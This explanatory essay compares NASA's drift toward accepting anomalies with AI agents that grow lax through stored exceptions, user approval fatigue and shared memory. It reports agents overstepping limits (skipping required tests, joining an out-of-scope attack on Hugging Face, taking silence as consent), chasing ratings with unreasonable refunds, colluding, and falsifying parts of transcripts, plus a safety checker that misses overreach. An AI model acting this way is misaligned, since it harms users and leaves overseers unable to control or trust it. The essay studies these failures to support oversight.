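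That decline looks like habituation, but habituation explains only a small part of why testers missed dangerous commands. They missed about 83 percent even early on, before a long run of harmless prompts could have reassured them, so the prompts probably never worked well for most people. The testers had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it planned to replace manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

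For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About a third of the 107 had become less careful over time, and 31.8 percent supervised an agent less once it had performed reliably. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions until the requests started to look alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that with three hours to deliver something, they would ship the code without reading it if it worked.

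Users may approve an agent's actions because of production pressure more than trust. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, so a tool shouldn't treat past approvals as a lasting preference.

Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make people more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could have led people both to hear about more problems and to approve more. Hearing about problems that never hurt them may have reassured these developers, as in the near-miss experiments, but a one-time survey can't establish that.

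### Reviewers of agents' code

Agents also submit finished code to public software projects, where a person decides whether to accept it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such submissions. It compares the first half of each reviewer's history with the second.

Approvals of code written by AI agents rose from 30.1 percent in the first half to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

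Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a reasonable increase in trust, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers often write comments to point out what needs fixing, so better code would produce the same pattern. All four main agents received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues admit they had no direct measure of whether the code improved.

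Oversight does not always get worse. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which participants worked with an agent on a task with a silent defect that a generic check might not expose. Some participants only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work, but their oversight improved in the second round.

### Earned trust and normalized trust

Users normalize deviance when they check an agent less because its mistakes haven't hurt them yet. If they check less because it makes fewer serious mistakes, their trust is earned. The same person can check less for both reasons.

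Some evidence suggests that users' growing trust in agents is earned. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also compared its usage data with METR's tests, in which a model could complete tasks that would take a person about five hours, and concluded that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. But an agent that can finish a long task may still occasionally do something disastrous while working on it.

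People also check riskier actions more carefully, as they would if their trust were reasonable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. Wu and colleagues found that developers adjusted less to the task. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between types of work explained only 2.1 percent. Trust based on an agent's record should depend more on what the agent is doing, although most of the variation remained unexplained.

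Approval rates can't show whether users are checking their agents less carefully. Suppose a user's agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, and the share of harmful actions she catches falls over time from half to a tenth.

| | Harmful actions proposed | Share she catches | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Later, with a much better agent | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |
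| Later, with a slightly better agent | 8 | 10% | 7.2 |

She is safer with the much better agent, even though she has almost stopped checking, and less safe with the slightly better one. Her approval rate is above 99.9 percent in all three cases. But if she has the much better agent take three times as many actions, 5.4 harmful ones get through each month, more than at the start.

To tell earned trust from fading attention, researchers would have to measure how often unchecked actions were harmful, using a random sample for each model and type of task. Planting harmless test prompts among the same users' real ones for several months would show whether their attention was fading. It would also help to know whether users trust the agent less after it makes a serious mistake or when they move it to riskier work, as they should if their trust was earned.

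Anthropic published something close to an error rate after using a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. But these percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and users may have chosen manual approval for their riskier projects.

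The automatic check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, though the sample is small and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

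Few people seem to review requests that carefully, and this is the best argument for the change Anthropic then made. On August 14, 2026, it made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, while still recommending that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For everyday work, a user who reads none of the requests is now following the tool's default.

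## AI agents that remember their past exceptions

A past approval can mislead an agent, just as it can mislead an automatic check. Many agents now have persistent memory, which means they store text and read it again in later tasks. An approval can therefore outlast the session in which the user gave it, and an agent could build up a history of exceptions much as an organization does.

The language model inside such an agent doesn't change between tasks. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed, and it starts each task with no recollection of the last. Anything that carries over has to reach the model as text in its context, which is the material it reads before acting. That text can come from several places:

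- records of earlier tasks, with the agent's actions and their results
- summaries, rules or skills that a model wrote after reading those records
- notes or instruction files that the agent reads at the start of every task
- files or message boards that several agents share

An agent can't read thousands of old records for every task, so software usually searches for the few that most resemble the new task and adds them to the context as examples. Summaries and rules save space, but whoever writes them has to decide which details matter and when the lesson applies.

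### A test skipped during an outage

Suppose a company requires its coding agent to run an integration test, which checks that a program's parts work together, before releasing any change to the payment system. One night, payments stop working while the test server is down. An engineer tells the agent to release a fix without the test. The fix works, and the agent stores a note: "Outage, test server down. User approved release without integration test. Payments restored."

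That weekend, a model summarizes the week's notes and writes: "Payment fixes: release without integration test. User approved, worked well." The summary leaves out the outage, so the user's permission to skip the test for one night now looks like a standing preference.

Two weeks later another engineer asks for a small change to the payment page. Nothing is broken and the test server is running. The memory search returns the rule because it mentions payments. The agent skips the test, the change happens to work, and the agent stores a second success. The next summary can draw on two cases, one of which involved no outage.

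Deleting the rule might not solve the problem, because the record of the second release would still show an agent skipping the test and succeeding. A model that summarized that record could write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A stored rule influences the agent's actions, those actions are recorded, and a model derives a new rule from the record. The new rule contains the same error even if the model that writes it has no access to the old one.

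The log of the second release doesn't show why the agent skipped the test. The agent may have reasoned that the user had allowed this before, so it was allowed now. It may have copied the example in its context without considering whether anyone had given permission. Or the company's testing requirement may have dropped out of the context. Only in the first case is the agent using precedent to rationalize a new exception. The repair depends on the cause, because restoring a missing rule won't help much if the agent has read the rule and thinks it has permission to ignore it.

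### When stored exceptions take over

An agent that copies its own past won't drift from copying alone. A simple model illustrates why, though it doesn't describe any real agent.

An agent's memory can be modeled as an urn holding ten stored cases. The agent ran the test in nine of them and skipped it in one. For each new task, the agent draws a case at random, does what it did in that case, then puts the case back and adds a new one of the same kind.

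After one task, there is a 10 percent chance that 2 of the 11 cases are exceptions, or 18.2 percent, and a 90 percent chance that 1 of 11 is, or 9.1 percent. The average of these outcomes is still exactly 10 percent, and it stays at 10 percent however many tasks follow. (Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn.)

Single runs can end up far apart, though. In about 31 percent of runs, the agent draws no exceptions in the first 20 tasks, which leaves 1 exception among 30 cases. In other runs, an early draw or two pushes the share up. Each new case changes the share less as the urn fills, so the share eventually settles. It settles above 20 percent in about 13 percent of runs and below 5 percent in about 37 percent. Someone who audited one agent and found that a quarter of its stored cases were exceptions couldn't tell from this alone whether something had pushed the agent toward exceptions or the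 share had risen by chance.

If each new exception adds two cases to the urn while each compliant task still adds one, the average share of exceptions rises to 10.7 percent after the first task, roughly 35 percent after 100, and a little over 60 percent after 1,000. It keeps moving toward 100 percent as long as each exception adds more cases than each compliant task.

A real exception could gain this advantage in several ways. An agent might write both a record and a rule after an unusual task, but only a record after a routine one. A system that stores only highly rated tasks will favor exceptions if users like the faster results. A rule that has lost its condition also matches more searches, since "skip the test for payment fixes" applies to far more tasks than "skip the test when the test server is down". But if the agent stored two copies of every case, the average would stay at 10 percent.

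Exceptions can also die out. Suppose the agent draws three times, putting each case back, and follows the majority. If 10 percent of stored cases are exceptions, it will make an exception in only 2.8 percent of new tasks, so exceptions become rarer. They become more common if 60 percent of stored cases are exceptions, because the agent will then make one in 64.8 percent of new tasks. The balance point under this rule is 50 percent, and the long-run outcome depends heavily on whether the agent starts above or below it.

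### Agents that repeat what they retrieve

Real agents do seem to copy past examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents, mostly running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The agents started with 100 to 180 stored examples and retrieved one to four for each task.

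Xiong and colleagues compared several ways of adding to this memory. Some agents kept only their starting examples, while others stored every task they attempted. In between, some stored only what a language model judged to be good work, and some stored only work that came close enough to the known correct answer. Success rates differed widely:

| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
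|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every task | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Tasks a language model approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Tasks checked against the answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

An agent that stored everything did worse than one that learned nothing new, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. Careful selection of what to store more than doubled the medical agent's accuracy, so memory can also help. Having a language model approve what was stored helped the medical agent, but the model approved so much bad driving that the driving agent did worse than with its starting examples alone.

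When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents' answers also tended to resemble the stored answer. This alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Xiong and colleagues found stronger evidence by letting the driving agent retrieve the same cases as before, but with its own stored answers replaced by correct ones. The agent did better, so its past mistakes had been making its later work worse. When it had been storing everything, the gap between the original and corrected versions grew as it completed more tasks.

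These agents were copying a pattern. Each record contained a task and an answer, but no rule that the agent had broken or been allowed to break, so the agents had no past exception to cite.

Wang and colleagues studied agents that also store rules. They ran three open models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it, on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds in which it could update its memory but not its weights, and then attempted tasks it had not practiced.

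Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, agents succeeded 53.5 percent of the time with stored records alone and 49.3 percent with both records and stored rules. Adding rules lowered the success rate in seven of the nine combinations. On the science tasks, Llama-4-Scout fell from 20.0 to 7.2 percent, below its 9.4 percent success rate with no memory from earlier tasks, but Gemma rose from 51.7 to 56.3 percent.

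Wang and colleagues also found that flawed rules were associated with later flawed rules, as they would expect if errors led to more errors. They say only that the evidence is consistent with this idea, since an agent that misunderstands a task could make the same mistake twice even without memory. Their benchmarks measured task success, not obedience, so a bad rule in these experiments was a mistake about how to do something. In the outage example, the user had approved a real exception, and the error was applying it too widely. The same process could affect both kinds of error, but the experiments tested only mistakes about how to do a task.

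### A refund at round 60

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) directly studied unsafe conduct in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They gave a coding agent, built on the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B, three rounds of practice at fixing software bugs. After each round, the agent condensed its experience into strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its context.

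The agent refused 99.4 percent of the harmful requests without the strategies and 54.4 percent with them. The share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

Precedent can't easily explain this decline. The agent had practiced on ordinary bugs, which gave it nothing to refuse, so its memory presumably held no earlier exception to its usual refusals. Advice on completing coding tasks may instead have made it less likely to refuse. Any long text about programming might have had a similar effect, and a comparison with irrelevant text of the same length would help rule that out.

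Shao and colleagues suspected that agents relied on memories uncritically, so they told the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it must decide for itself. The refusal rate rose to 66.9 percent, which reversed a little over a quarter of the decline. The agent was probably treating old strategies partly as instructions, but something else seems to account for most of the decline.

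In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. They tested seven leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In more than 60 percent of cases with a history, the models chose whatever had earned good feedback before, even when it harmed the user or the business. They never did so without a history.

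One medical agent had a history of users responding well to reassurance and breathing exercises, and it offered them to a user who had been shot. The contrast with the runs without memory is strong evidence that the histories caused this behavior. But the researchers wrote the histories, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would acquire one like this through ordinary work.

In a longer simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of conversation and stored its experience. The researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. It behaved about as safely as at the start until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Its logs record that between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then came to associate refunds with high ratings and began to grant refunds too freely.

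Of these experiments, this one looks most like normalization of deviance. The agent made an exception, nothing bad followed, and the exception became its usual practice. But the agent seems to have granted the refund because refunds earned good ratings, not because it took an earlier refund as permission. That reasoning is closer to NASA's argument from clean flights than to its reliance on past waivers. The experiment also covers only one simulated history, with ten test requests at each stage, and the researchers identified the decisive refund after they knew that the collapse had occurred.

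The collapse was sudden, but in other experiments in the paper, models that retrained their own weights became less cautious gradually. A single entry can change a memory a lot, so a long record of good conduct may give little warning of a collapse.

### Easy problems and successful collusion

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewards could weaken a habit that agents had learned in training. The agents solved math problems either with a coding tool or by reasoning without it. They lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

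Using the tool therefore carried an extra half-point penalty. It was worth using on an easy problem only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by about 42 percentage points, while an increase of 10 percentage points was enough on a hard problem. An agent was usually right to skip the tool on easy problems, but this didn't mean the tool was unnecessary on hard ones.

Han and colleagues had agents read a growing history of easy problems over five rounds, then tested them on hard ones. A small Qwen model had been trained to use the tool with GRPO, a method that rewards good answers. It used the tool on 57.3 percent of hard problems at first and 17.2 percent by the end, and its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. Without this training, the same model's tool use fell from 45.2 to 24.8 percent, but its accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6 to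 47.1 percent.

The agents had learned from a record that didn't cover the conditions they later faced, much as NASA could learn little from warm launches about a cold one. Skipping the tool probably wasn't deviance, because the training encouraged tool use but no rule required it. The agents were following what had worked on easier problems, and nothing suggests that they were citing an exception.

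In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent. If too few did, each colluder lost 20 percent, and an agent that stayed out kept what it had. So colluding was profitable on average only if it was more likely to succeed than fail. All eight agents saw the others' choices and the outcome.

Collusion generally spread over three rounds when it required only two or four of the eight agents. When it required six or all eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. Training against collusion lowered the starting rate but didn't stop it from rising afterward. One method lowered the starting rate from 76.8 percent to 35.7 percent when four colluders were enough. Whether exceptions spread or died out therefore depended on their early success, as in the urn when the agent follows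 the majority.

Han and colleagues publish the agents' reasoning from one game, in which five of the eight agents colluded in the first round. Two of the three that had not colluded looked up that result and noted that others might be thinking the same way. Seven agents colluded in the second round and all eight in the third.

This comes closer to precedent, because the agents referred to past departures when choosing to depart again. But they used the earlier round to predict whether collusion would benefit them, not to argue that it was now allowed. The choice was also described in the game as sharing or keeping information, so the agents may not have recognized collusion as misconduct.

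The results of a bargaining experiment were more encouraging. Eight agents argued over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to raise it and others to lower it. Untrained Qwen agents and agents running on GPT-4.1-mini increasingly abandoned their assigned side. Agents trained to keep to their roles rarely broke them, and did so no more often in later rounds. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment is fragile and that experience actively erodes it, which is too sweeping given this result.

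*Agent Drift* (2026) gives some of the most precise figures on drift over time, all from 847 simulated workflows. In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and affected 53.2 percent of financial analysis systems within 500 interactions. Drift also sped up, with a stability score falling by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 points later. Like the 1,000-task figure for the urn, these results follow from the assumptions of a simulation, and they can't establish how quickly agents drift in use.

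### Agents that followed one another

The experiments gave agents little chance to argue about rules. OpenAI's agents had far more chance to do so when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and they wrote out their reasoning as they went. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied that reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

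The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, which worked as a common memory. Agents running out of budget left their findings there, and later agents read them and continued the work.

Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted this and then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

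This agent gave other agents' conduct as a reason for its own, something none of the experiments clearly show. But those other agents were acting at the same time, and nobody with authority over the test had accepted their conduct. The agent's other stated reason was that its task was impossible, and it is hard to say which reason mattered more.

Most agents seem to have had more practical motives. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. Ninety-seven wanted information about the program that would score them, or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. No label covered following the example of others, so the figures don't show how common that reason was. They also don't show whether agents imitated one another or reached the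 same decision independently because they had the same training and faced the same kind of impossible task.

There is better evidence that agents copied one another's working habits. When the board became crowded, one agent set up a personal inbox and told the others how to use it. About eight hours later another agent created one, and within minutes a third looked at it, called it a "new convention" and made its own. The episode shows that a practice could pass between agents through shared text alone, though agents might not copy misconduct as easily as they copied a convenient inbox.

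The clearest use of precedent concerned the agents' own rule that only one agent at a time should change certain shared files. One of these files had vanished, and the agent responsible for it had stopped responding. Another agent had a copy and asked itself whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It then called an earlier case a "precedent". In that case, an agent had waited before making an emergency change that others had approved. The agent with the copy decided to do the same, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected. The agent responsible for the file later returned and thanked it.

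This is rationalization by precedent in the strict sense, since the agent cited an accepted exception as its reason for making another. But the agent used the precedent carefully, keeping the waiting period that had made the earlier exception reasonable. In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and took the silence as consent. Nothing in the report connects this case to an earlier exception, but it shows how an agent can follow a safeguard's procedure without serving its purpose.

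Refusals sometimes had an effect too. One agent considered the attack malicious and did not take part. Another, which had access to an email account, asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner. A third agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the second agent complied. But no agent alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it.

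All of this happened within a few days, so the attack is poor evidence of slow drift. Many of the agents also knew they were breaking the rules, whereas Vaughan's engineers believed they were following them. The evidence is also limited because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to go through about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues report that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what caused its decision.

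### How agents differ from organizations

A manager who approved a waiver last year may not want to admit that it was a mistake, but an agent that reads about an old exception has no career or reputation tied to it. In principle, this should make a bad precedent easier for the agent to abandon.

Agents also have no schedule of their own, but they can still be put under pressure. A user with a deadline may tell an agent to hurry, and the refund experiment shows that customer ratings can affect an agent much as sales targets affect staff. OpenAI's agents had limited budgets and were trying to pass their test. Yet some of them hurt their own chances of passing in order to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit well with a simple comparison to ambitious employees.

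In one respect, an agent starts every task like an engineer who joins a plant after the eighth exception. It reads that the team releases payment fixes without a test, but it doesn't remember the outage. The model's training remains, however. The coding agent that refused barely half of harmful requests with its stored strategies refused nearly all of them without those strategies. Clearing the memory restores the original model, but an organization has no comparable way to make its staff forget what they have come to accept.

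Researchers can test whether a note in an agent's memory caused a decision by removing the note. They could run the payment task 100 times with the note about the outage in memory and 100 times without it, changing nothing else. If the agent skipped the test far more often with the note, they would know the note was responsible. They could then restore the missing words about the outage and see whether the agent ran the test again. Researchers couldn't do this experiment on the people who decided to launch Challenger, because they couldn't remove an earlier waiver from those people's memories and rerun the decision.

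Erasing one entry is less reliable than emptying the whole memory, because later records and rules may preserve the same mistake. Logs can also be wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogs 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and no agent in those cases had taken effective steps to erase evidence from its logs. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

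A company can run thousands of copies of one model, which makes a shared memory much more powerful than a private one. Suppose 1 customer in 1,000 makes an unreasonable request and would give the agent a high rating for granting it. An agent that handles ten customers a day would meet such a request about once in 100 days. A thousand agents sharing one memory would meet ten a day, and each could read about the first success almost immediately. In the urn, exceptions reached a majority after 1,000 tasks, which the thousand agents would complete in about two and a half hours.

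Copies are also poor checks on one another. If ten engineers with different backgrounds approve a waiver, their agreement is some evidence that it is sound, but ten copies that read the same misleading note may all make the same mistake. Copies don't always agree, because a model can respond differently by chance or after small changes in its context, as the agent that stayed out of the attack shows. A correction can spread as fast as a mistake, because a company that fixes the shared note corrects it for every copy that reads it.

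## What stops the drift

An organization is much harder to correct than a shared note, and the correction may not last. After Challenger, NASA had a detailed official diagnosis, strong reasons to act on it, and extra money. It flew 87 more missions without losing a shuttle, then lost Columbia in much the same way.

### What NASA changed after 1986

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's safety staff played almost no part in important decisions. Nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the conference call on the night before the launch. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety throughout the agency. Of his 20 staff, one spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

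NASA's response went well beyond replacing managers. The main changes, according to Vaughan, were these:

- Engineers reviewed every problem on the Critical Items List and fixed what they could.
- The agency began recording all anomalies so that engineers could follow them over time.
- Working engineers could attend every level of the Flight Readiness Review, where previously they had attended only the lower ones.
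- Astronauts joined management and helped to authorize launches.
- Control of the shuttle program moved from Houston to headquarters.
- A new safety office at headquarters reported directly to the head of NASA.

The Commission had recommended a safety office with "direct authority" over safety across the agency and no dependence on the programs it oversaw. The office NASA set up fell short of this. NASA appointed an associate administrator to run it, George Rodney from the contractor Martin Marietta, but each NASA center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director.

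Some departures from the Commission's wording may have been improvements. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted six recommendations that NASA had carried out differently from how they were written. In one case, NASA had a safety panel report to the new safety office instead of the shuttle program manager, and officials said this made the panel more independent. But in 1990 the GAO found that the safety offices at NASA's centers got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA never switched to central funding.

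Later decisions undid other reforms. In 1996 NASA began handing shuttle operations and much of the responsibility for safety to a single contractor, and it dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. An outside panel reviewed the contract that November and found no unacceptable new risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team concluded that the program was using past success to justify accepting more risk. By 2003 one safety official in Houston held four roles, which required him to give an independent assessment of his own work.

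### Why the pattern returned

Vaughan thinks the remedies did not match the causes. The Commission had treated schedule pressure as something NASA's leaders created, so it told them to fly only as often as their resources allowed. But the White House and Congress controlled those resources. They cut the budget after an initial increase and gave NASA a space station to build, with its own deadlines. Structural secrecy also persisted, because senior reviewers still relied on project engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

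The reforms also made people overconfident. Before the Columbia board published its report, many at NASA believed the agency had changed too much for Challenger to be relevant. The board found that the sheer number of changes had strengthened their belief that the system was safe.

NASA probably did make the shuttle safer with its reforms, partly by redesigning the booster joint, without changing how it dealt with a familiar anomaly elsewhere on the vehicle. If each flight had still carried a risk of 1 in 25, the chance of 87 clean flights in a row would have been only about 3 percent. Vaughan points out that once there is another accident, people tend to overlook the mistakes the reforms prevented.

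### What became of the 2003 recommendations

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before flying again, the journalist Graham Warwick reported. The Board had "no confidence" that vigilance after the accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. Its main organizational remedy was an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them". "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

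NASA heard about the Board's idea before the report came out and rushed to design a safety center, but the Board had meant something else. NASA kept the center and by 2004 described it as a source of independent testing and analysis. It then set up a separate technical authority under the chief engineer.

The Board was much vaguer about how to change NASA's culture. NASA asked contractors to bid over the Christmas holidays for the work, and wanted its culture transformed within 36 months. Vaughan found it ironic that NASA was trying to reduce production pressure on such a tight schedule. The winning firm, relying on a survey that 40 percent of staff answered, concentrated on teaching managers to listen and engineers to speak up.

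A task group appointed to check NASA's progress concluded that the agency had met the intent of the management recommendations, according to its report, posted on SpaceRef. Seven of its members were far less satisfied. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, describe managers who called a requirement mandatory and then made it a goal when it proved difficult. More people were speaking up than before the accident, but "not many more were listening". NASA also decided not to pursue possible ice damage to two of the orbiter's doors, officially because of "flight history", meaning that nothing critical had hit them before.

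The seven members partly blamed the launch date, which NASA moved 14 times in two and a half years. The next launch often seemed only a few months away, so engineers chose solutions they could finish quickly. Several said they would have chosen different ones had they known how long the fleet would be grounded. Crippen and colleagues acknowledge that they had the benefit of hindsight, and they praise much of the workforce.

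Discovery flew on July 26, 2005, and its tank shed another large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. This time NASA stopped flying for almost a year. The shuttles made 22 flights after Columbia without another loss, but that doesn't show the second set of reforms worked, since NASA had flown 87 missions without a loss after the first set.

### Remedies for each step of the drift

Most of the usual remedies have never been tested in a controlled trial. The evidence for them comes from accident reports and from organizations with good records, so one way to judge a remedy is to ask which step in the drift it would interrupt.

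A fixed baseline stops the last exception from becoming the new normal. At the plant with a pressure limit of 100, the request form could print that limit beside the last accepted value, so a reviewer would see that 121 is 21 percent above the limit and not just 10 percent above the last exception. This only works if someone has measured the baseline. Before Discovery's flight, some officials called the modified fuel tank "safer" or even the "safest ever", although nobody had established a baseline for the old tanks or measured the improvement. Seeing the original limit may not be enough either, since NASA's engineers accepted O-ring erosion even though they knew the design allowed none.

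When an exception has a written reason and an expiry date, people have to justify it again instead of inheriting it. NASA's waivers came with reasons, but many stayed in force. In 2003 the Critical Items List included 4,222 items whose failure could destroy an orbiter and its crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers. More than 36 percent of those waivers, over 1,100, had not been reviewed in ten years.

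A two-year expiry date would have forced NASA to review about six waivers every working day, and renewals would probably have become automatic. So an organization also has to keep the number of waivers small. The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, grants few waivers. Its program managers can't adjust a requirement without approval from both the organization that owns the requirement and the one that verifies compliance.

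Telling people to have fewer waivers can backfire. After years of criticism for having too many, NASA's tank project listed its unmet requirements in a "Verification Limitations Document", which the project said would remove the need for waivers. A better measure would be the number of requirements that a project doesn't meet, whatever the project calls them.

Someone also needs to look at anomalies together, since any one of them may seem minor. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, said of the O-ring record that if anyone had assembled it properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you." He said this after the accident, when everyone knew which data to assemble. Vaughan writes that NASA then set up trend analysis and later let it deteriorate, while the Board says NASA still had no systematic procedure for it.

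Even a good procedure would have been hard to apply to NASA's records, because the agency's main problem database included only the foam strikes that managers had classified as In-Flight Anomalies. When they gave the October 2002 strike a lower status, they also removed it from the trend. The new safety center planned to recheck recurring anomalies that engineers had dismissed, going back to the first shuttle flight. Vaughan wondered whether it would have enough clout to overturn decisions that old.

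The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete. During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing. Managers wanted them to show a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the pictures. The Board thought managers should instead have asked for proof that the orbiter was unharmed. But no one can prove that a flight is completely safe, so people need to agree beforehand on what evidence will be enough. Otherwise they will settle the question when the schedule is tightest. Before Discovery's flight, NASA planned to wait until the Flight Readiness Review to finalize how much damage an orbiter could survive. That was far too late to guide the engineers modifying the fuel tank and building a sensor boom to inspect the orbiter in space.

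The best quantitative evidence concerns giving an independent body the authority to halt work. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit free of cost and schedule pressure, checks US Air Force rockets from design to launch and certifies in writing that each is ready. The Board reports a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with this check and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and experience, so the check may not account for all of this fivefold difference.

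The Navy's nuclear propulsion program had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the rule of thumb for clean records, that puts the accident rate below about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year. Its technical staff control the safety requirements rather than just advising the managers who have to meet the schedule. But the Board chose these organizations because they had succeeded, and it did not look for failures with a similar structure. People with the power to halt work also need independent funding. NASA's programs bought safety services from the centers, so the programs decided how much scrutiny to pay for.

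Confidential reporting is better suited to hidden departures from the rules than to ones that managers have approved, as they did at NASA. A hospital could learn from a report that its nurses share passwords, or an airline that two pilots skip their checks. People at NASA already knew about the foam. NASA also had an anonymous reporting system, but the Board still found that employees had trouble getting dissenting views to senior managers. None of these inquiries measured whether confidential reports slow the drift.

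### Keeping AI developers to a fixed baseline

Barkett and colleagues adapt several of these remedies to AI. They want safety staff who can halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, written answers to formal objections, and new safety evidence for each more capable generation of models. Earlier releases would then count as "precedent rather than proof". That phrase is poorly chosen, because precedent alone can do a lot of damage. The case for these measures comes from older industries, and we don't yet know how well they would work at an AI company.

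New evidence is easier to judge if some tests stay the same. A developer could run a core set on every release and publish each result beside all the earlier ones. Tests become less useful once models reach the maximum score or see the questions during training. Before replacing a test, the developer should run both the old and new versions on the same few models. Outsiders could then tell whether a better result came from a safer model or an easier test.

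Anthropic publishes reasons when it revises its policy. It could also state what evidence would make it reverse a change, and report results under both the old and new rules for a while. When it narrowed its threshold for automated research in July 2026, reporting under both definitions would have shown whether the new wording made a difference.

Outside evaluators can check whether a company follows its own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed them, but the promises are voluntary, so a company under pressure could restrict the evaluators' access, much as NASA cut its inspections. Barkett and colleagues propose evaluators who don't depend on developers for money or access and who can publish what they find.

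A law that required audits would make auditors' access harder to withdraw, but its effect would depend on what the audits covered and how often they took place. An auditor who examines only the latest release can't detect a moving baseline, so the law would have to cover earlier exceptions and the reasons for them. NASA's external safety panel was independent, but it inspected the program only occasionally and rarely heard about a problem that NASA's own engineers had not called serious.

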